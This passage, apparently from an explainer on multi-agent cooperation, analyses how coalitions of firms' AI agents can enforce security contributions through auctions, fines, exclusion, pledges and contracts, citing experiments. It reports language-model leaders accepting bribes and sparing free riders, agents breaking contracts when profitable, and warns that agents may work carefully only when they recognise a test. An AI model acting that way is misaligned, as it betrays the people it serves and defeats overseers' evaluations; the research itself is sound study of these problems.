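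Every second, each defender works out a bid for each task, equal to the task's value minus its cost. Chasing a known intruder starts with a value of 1.2, plus more if the intruder is close to the region and the defender can reach it in time. Two of the costs are:

travel = 0.15 × distance ÷ 25

loss of the defender = 0.5 ÷ (1 + number of active teammates)

A defender 10 units from an intruder subtracts 0.06 from its bid for travel, and one 60 units away subtracts 0.36. If they are otherwise equal, the nearer one wins the task. The deduction for losing a defender is 0.125 while all four are active and 0.5 for the last one, since its loss would leave the region unguarded. The language model chooses among preset weightings, ranks the intruders and can add a small bonus to tasks it selects, but it does not write the bid itself.

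Intruders got through in 15% of games when the defenders used the auction, 32% when one model gave all the orders, and 29% when each defender took the task it had bid highest on. Without the auction, two or more defenders were doing the same task in 68% of checks. With the auction, this never happened on a perfect network, but it happened in 27% of checks when the defenders' radios had a short range.

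The formula also protected the team from errors in its own model's judgement. When Ullah and colleagues let the same inexpensive model set the formula's weights, intruders got through in 53% of games. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better when it set the weights.

These defenders are teammates with one goal, so none gains by bidding dishonestly. The bids are not payments, and no owner has to replace a lost defender. If the defenders belonged to rival firms, an agent could exaggerate its distance and leave the chase to another agent.

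Paying for the work can remove this temptation. Suppose any one of three firms could remove an intruder, at costs of 2, 5 and 9. The coalition gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid, which is 5. The cheapest firm earns 3 and cannot raise its pay by exaggerating its cost. The money has to come from dues that the firms paid in advance, because if the two losing firms had to split the 5, the firm with a cost of 5 could bid 3 instead and cut its share from 2.5 to 1.5. The auction also fails if the firms secretly agree to bid high.

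### Who does the punishing?

Once a coalition has divided the cost, it has to collect each member's share. In the linear game with five firms, a firm gains 6 by keeping its 10 units. A fine therefore has to exceed 6 to deter free riding, or 24 if the others catch only one free rider in four.

Someone also has to impose the fine. Suppose that a firm can take 3 units from a free rider for every unit it spends, as agents could in the 2025 sanctioning experiment. Imposing a large enough fine then costs the punisher slightly more than 2 units. If the fine persuades the free rider to contribute next time, each of the other four firms gains 4 units. Each would therefore gain by punishing, but would gain more if another firm did it. This is a volunteer's dilemma, and if the four cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody punishes is about 40%.

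An agent that contributes faithfully but leaves punishment to others is still free riding, and this is called second-order free riding. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether reputation could deal with both kinds of free riding. Their agents met new partners each round and could refuse to cooperate with those that had a bad record. An agent that sees only its partner's past choices cannot tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, so some agents also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

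Agents with the short record achieved 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, and agents with the longer one achieved only 23%, although in theory the longer record should help. Agents usually refused to cooperate with a partner that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation gave an agent very little benefit.

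### When the enforcer takes payments

A coalition can avoid second-order free riding by making one member responsible for fines. Baltaji and Varshney studied this arrangement in 4,320 games. In each game, one of five agents was the leader for all 15 rounds. Every agent received 10 points a round, and each point in the common pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every agent. The leader spent no points to impose fines, though the fined points disappeared.

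In some games, members could also offer the leader points, with a private note. A leader could accept the points and still fine the member who sent them. All agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders also had to maximise the group's earnings, and others had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were much more lenient with free riders who paid. When the record of payments and fines was private, the average fines on members who contributed nothing were:

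| Leader's goal | Fine if the member offered no payment | Fine if it offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A member that keeps its 10 points gains 3, 5 or 7 in a round, depending on the return from the pool. A fine of 7.7 outweighs any of these gains. A fine of 1.8 and a bribe of 1 total only 2.8, so a member that bribed the leader still came out ahead by free riding. Leaders who also had to serve the group fined so lightly that free riding usually left a member better off even without a bribe. These fines are averages over leaders with different limits on how much they could fine, so the net gain from free riding varied between members.

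Allowing members to bribe leaders lowered the Luna groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4% when the record was private. Members who contributed nothing and escaped a fine after offering a bribe did the same again in at least three-quarters of cases. When leaders refused a bribe, members contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members hardly ever offered bribes, but leaders punished too much. This was clearest in the games with a scripted free rider. When leaders pursued their own earnings and the record was private, the other members contributed as much as before, but the group earned 17.6% less. The scripted member's missing contribution explains only part of that loss. Fines probably explain most of the rest, since fining an agent that cannot change its behaviour only destroys points.

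In games that allowed payments, publishing everyone's contributions, payments and fines changed group earnings as follows. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Leader's goal | Luna | Luna with scripted free rider | Haiku | Haiku with scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Own and group earnings | −1.5%* | −12.4% | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
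| Group first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure clearly helped in only one case, when Haiku leaders put the group first and there was no scripted free rider. Members of those groups raised their average contribution from 1.9 to 2.8 points out of 10, which is still low. In the Luna groups, disclosure let members see that bribes worked, and they offered more of them.

A public record seems to help when it shows that others are contributing and that the leader is honest. Luna groups in which nobody could pay the leader earned between 1% and 6% more with a public record, although Baltaji and Varshney do not test the difference. They also made everything public at once, so their results cannot show whether members reacted to the leader's decisions or to one another's contributions.

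A coalition should therefore stop payments to its enforcer before it publishes anything. It could also replace the leader's judgement with a fixed schedule of fines, so that the enforcer cannot sell leniency. This works only for contributions that a program can measure.

The enforcer may not have to be permanent. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a planning agent that promotes cooperation among learning agents. In certain games, the learning agents kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planning agent off. Cooperation should last in this way in a weakest-link defence, where a member that trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to stop. In the linear public goods game, however, members would gain from free riding again as soon as the enforcer was gone.

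### Shutting out free riders

Excluding a free rider can hurt the other members much less than punishing it. If the four contributing firms could deny the free rider any benefit, it would end with 10 instead of 26, so it would rather contribute and end with 20. The four lose nothing by excluding it, so the threat is credible.

Language-model agents appear to respond to the threat of exclusion. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut links to those that did not cooperate.

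Exclusion is riskier in a real network. A firm that no longer receives warnings is easier to breach, and if its machines stay connected, an infection can spread from them to the firms that excluded it. The coalition may also have to disconnect the firm, which it will be reluctant to do if it is an important supplier.

Members might also defend themselves better if each deals with only a few neighbours. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that choose whether to attack others and whether to defend themselves, and that tend to copy agents with higher payoffs. Each attack lowers the attacker's payoff by *c*, and a successful one raises it by *b*. Attacking a defended target therefore loses on average when the defence works more often than 1 − *c*/*b*. If *c* is 0.4 and *b* is 1, the defence has to work more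 than 60% of the time.

The simulation compared agents that could meet anyone with agents on a grid that met only their four neighbours. On the grid, defenders formed clusters that attackers could not easily break into, and peaceful defenders took over under a much wider range of conditions. Bashir and colleagues conclude that local organisation can make a network safer without extra incentives to defend.

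However, agents in the model have almost no incentive to free ride. A defender whose partner does not attack still earns more than it spends on defence. In the main comparison, defending against an attacker is also worthwhile as long as it works more than 20% of the time. The result therefore concerns how attackers die out and has little bearing on how to make a reluctant member contribute. The two populations also differ in size, with 10,000 agents on the grid and 100 in the mixed group, where chance has more influence.

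### Pledges that bind only if others join

A firm willing to pay may hold back for fear of being the only one. It can remove this risk by promising to contribute only if enough others make the same promise. In the five-firm game, choosing how many signatures to require involves a trade-off. The table shows what firms end with if exactly the required number sign, and how likely the pledge is to take effect if each firm independently signs with 95% probability.

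| Signatures needed | Each signer ends with | Each firm outside ends with | Chance of taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 98% |
| 5 | 20 | No firm is outside | 77% |

If the pledge needs all five signatures, no firm can free ride on it, because a firm that refuses to sign ends the agreement and gets 10 instead of 20. But one faulty agent or stubborn owner can end it too. With a lower threshold, the pledge survives a refusal, but each firm then hopes to be the one that stays out. A threshold of two would be useless, because the signers would get 8, less than they have without any defence.

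In a weakest-link defence, requiring every signature is less of a gamble, since no firm gains by staying out.

In the closest test with language models, Tewolde and colleagues offered agents a mediator. An agent could let the mediator choose for it, and the mediator's choice depended on how many others had done the same. In a three-player public goods game, for example, the mediator could contribute for all three players if they all delegated, and contribute nothing otherwise. Each player would then get 1.5 if all three delegated and 1 if any refused.

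The agents had to design the mediators themselves and vote on the designs. Across four games, mediation achieved about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 59% for repeated play. GPT-4o achieved only 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. Delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the designs in the two easiest games, but under a much smaller share in the public goods game. Even under a good design, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to cooperate, so the members need some way to start cooperating.

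### Contracts that move money

A contract can make free riders compensate the others. If each of the five firms agrees to pay 2 units to every other firm whenever it withholds its contribution, a firm that withholds gains 6 but pays out 8 in total. The payment goes to the other firms, whereas a fine in Baltaji and Varshney's games destroys value.

Contracts did best of the arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tested, achieving about 80% of the possible gain. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed would have made contributing at least as profitable as free riding, whatever the others did. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, groups under both contracts and mediators came to achieve almost the whole gain. In Huynh's catastrophe game, by contrast, copying the highest earner could favour the model that contributed least.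 Whether competition between agents helps or harms the group therefore depends largely on the rules.

The experiment's software tracked every choice under these contracts and moved the points automatically, an advantage that real contracts lack. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when promises are harder to keep. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, and each gave up a chip of the matching colour for every step. On some boards, each player needed two chips that only its partner had.

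Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for a partner's later step, but 32% of these promises failed when they came due. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smallest Qwen model. Some players had run out of chips, so not every failure was a betrayal.

| Arrangement on boards where each player needs the other | Both players finish |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
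| Contract in code, carried out automatically | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, which a judge model interprets | 46% |

The contract in ordinary language did worse than no contract, although its terms were about as generous as those of the contract in code. Both contracts covered too few squares, so the players still had to make deals. Under the contract in ordinary language they made only half as many, and they usually cited the contract when they declined one. Firms that sign a vague defence agreement might similarly assume that it covers work nobody is doing.

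Wyse and colleagues also tested boards on which one player could finish alone. A contract written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no clear difference to the stronger player's. A firm that can isolate itself at little cost is in the stronger player's position, so the others may have to pay it to sign a contract. Most of these results come from a single run per board, and none of the six models is recent.

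Instructing an agent to honour its contracts is a weaker substitute for enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them. Forbidding this in the prompt made them more reliable but often lowered their earnings, which gives an owner a reason to leave the instruction out.

### What a contract cannot see

Even a perfectly enforced contract can depend only on things that somebody can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a contract cannot distinguish between two situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents will fall short of the best outcome in at least one of them, because the same rule has to apply in both. The paper concludes that "no realistic mechanism" can remove this loss.

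The theorem assumes most of what it proves, so it is less surprising than it sounds. It applies only where, whatever the rules, self-interest sometimes leads away from the best outcome. Huang and colleagues accept that this condition fails if a contract can cover everything, or if members can make unlimited payments that depend on the right result. The abstract of the conference version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses the narrower phrase "no common mechanism". The theorem's importance depends on how often real coalitions meet the condition, and hidden effort is a good reason to think that many do.

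Suppose the contract lets the firms check that a member's agent is running, but not how carefully it reads the traffic. Reading carefully costs that member 2 more and is worth 1 to each of the five firms. A selfish agent reads carelessly because careful reading would cost its firm more than the firm gains, even though it would leave the group 3 better off.

Huang and colleagues propose agents that also care about the group. Such an agent maximises

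own payoff + *λ* × (total payoff of all members)

Reading carefully changes this by −1 + 3*λ*, so the agent reads carefully if *λ* is above one-third. In the experiments, agents of this kind did better than selfish ones at managing a shared resource and in social dilemmas with hidden effort. Contracts also helped but did not close the gap.

This solution has the same weakness as guilt in Clean Up, because selfish agents can exploit agents with a high *λ*. Huang and colleagues therefore want a way to certify to others that an agent is cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that instructions to be cooperative can help when developers and users choose to use them. Certification would also have to cover an agent's instructions, since Huynh and colleagues showed how much one sentence can change an agent's behavior.

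### Which arrangement suits which task?

Each way of enforcing payment depends on what members can observe, on whether a threat is believable and on whom they trust.

| Arrangement | What somebody must be able to observe | What makes the threat credible | Whom members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members fine one another | Each member's contribution | Punishing is worth its cost to at least one member | Nobody in particular |
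| A leader imposes fines | Each member's contribution | The leader gains nothing from leniency | The leader |
| Exclusion | Who has contributed | Shutting a member out costs the others little | Whoever controls access |
| Conditional pledge | Who has signed, and whether they then deliver | The agreement lapses if too few sign | Whoever counts the signatures and carries out the pledges |
| Contract | The actions that trigger a payment | Members have deposited money in advance | Whoever decides whether a member broke the terms |

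Installing security updates is the easiest case for the five firms. A program can check which version a machine is running, so a contract with automatic payments would work. Updating is also a weakest-link task, which suits a pledge that takes effect only if every firm signs.

A coalition can easily withhold threat intelligence from non-contributors, so exclusion is the natural threat, but someone has to judge whether a member's reports are any good. A small reward may also do much to encourage reporting once agents can prepare reports with little effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models did not help others even when they understood the task and lost nothing by helping, but that tiny incentives changed this.

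Joint monitoring is the hardest case because careful and careless work look alike. The coalition could tell them apart by planting harmless test intrusions. Suppose a firm saves 6 a month by watching carelessly, and that a careful agent catches 90% of the tests while a careless one catches 30%. With one test a month, carelessness raises the chance of a miss from 10% to 70%, so a fine of more than 10 per miss would, on average, outweigh the saving. Careful firms would still pay about 1 a month on average for honest misses, but the coalition could return the fines to all members in equal shares.

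The tests have to look like real attacks, or agents will learn to work hard only when they recognise a test. Whoever plants the tests will also learn where each firm's defences are weakest, so rival firms would probably want an outsider to plant them.
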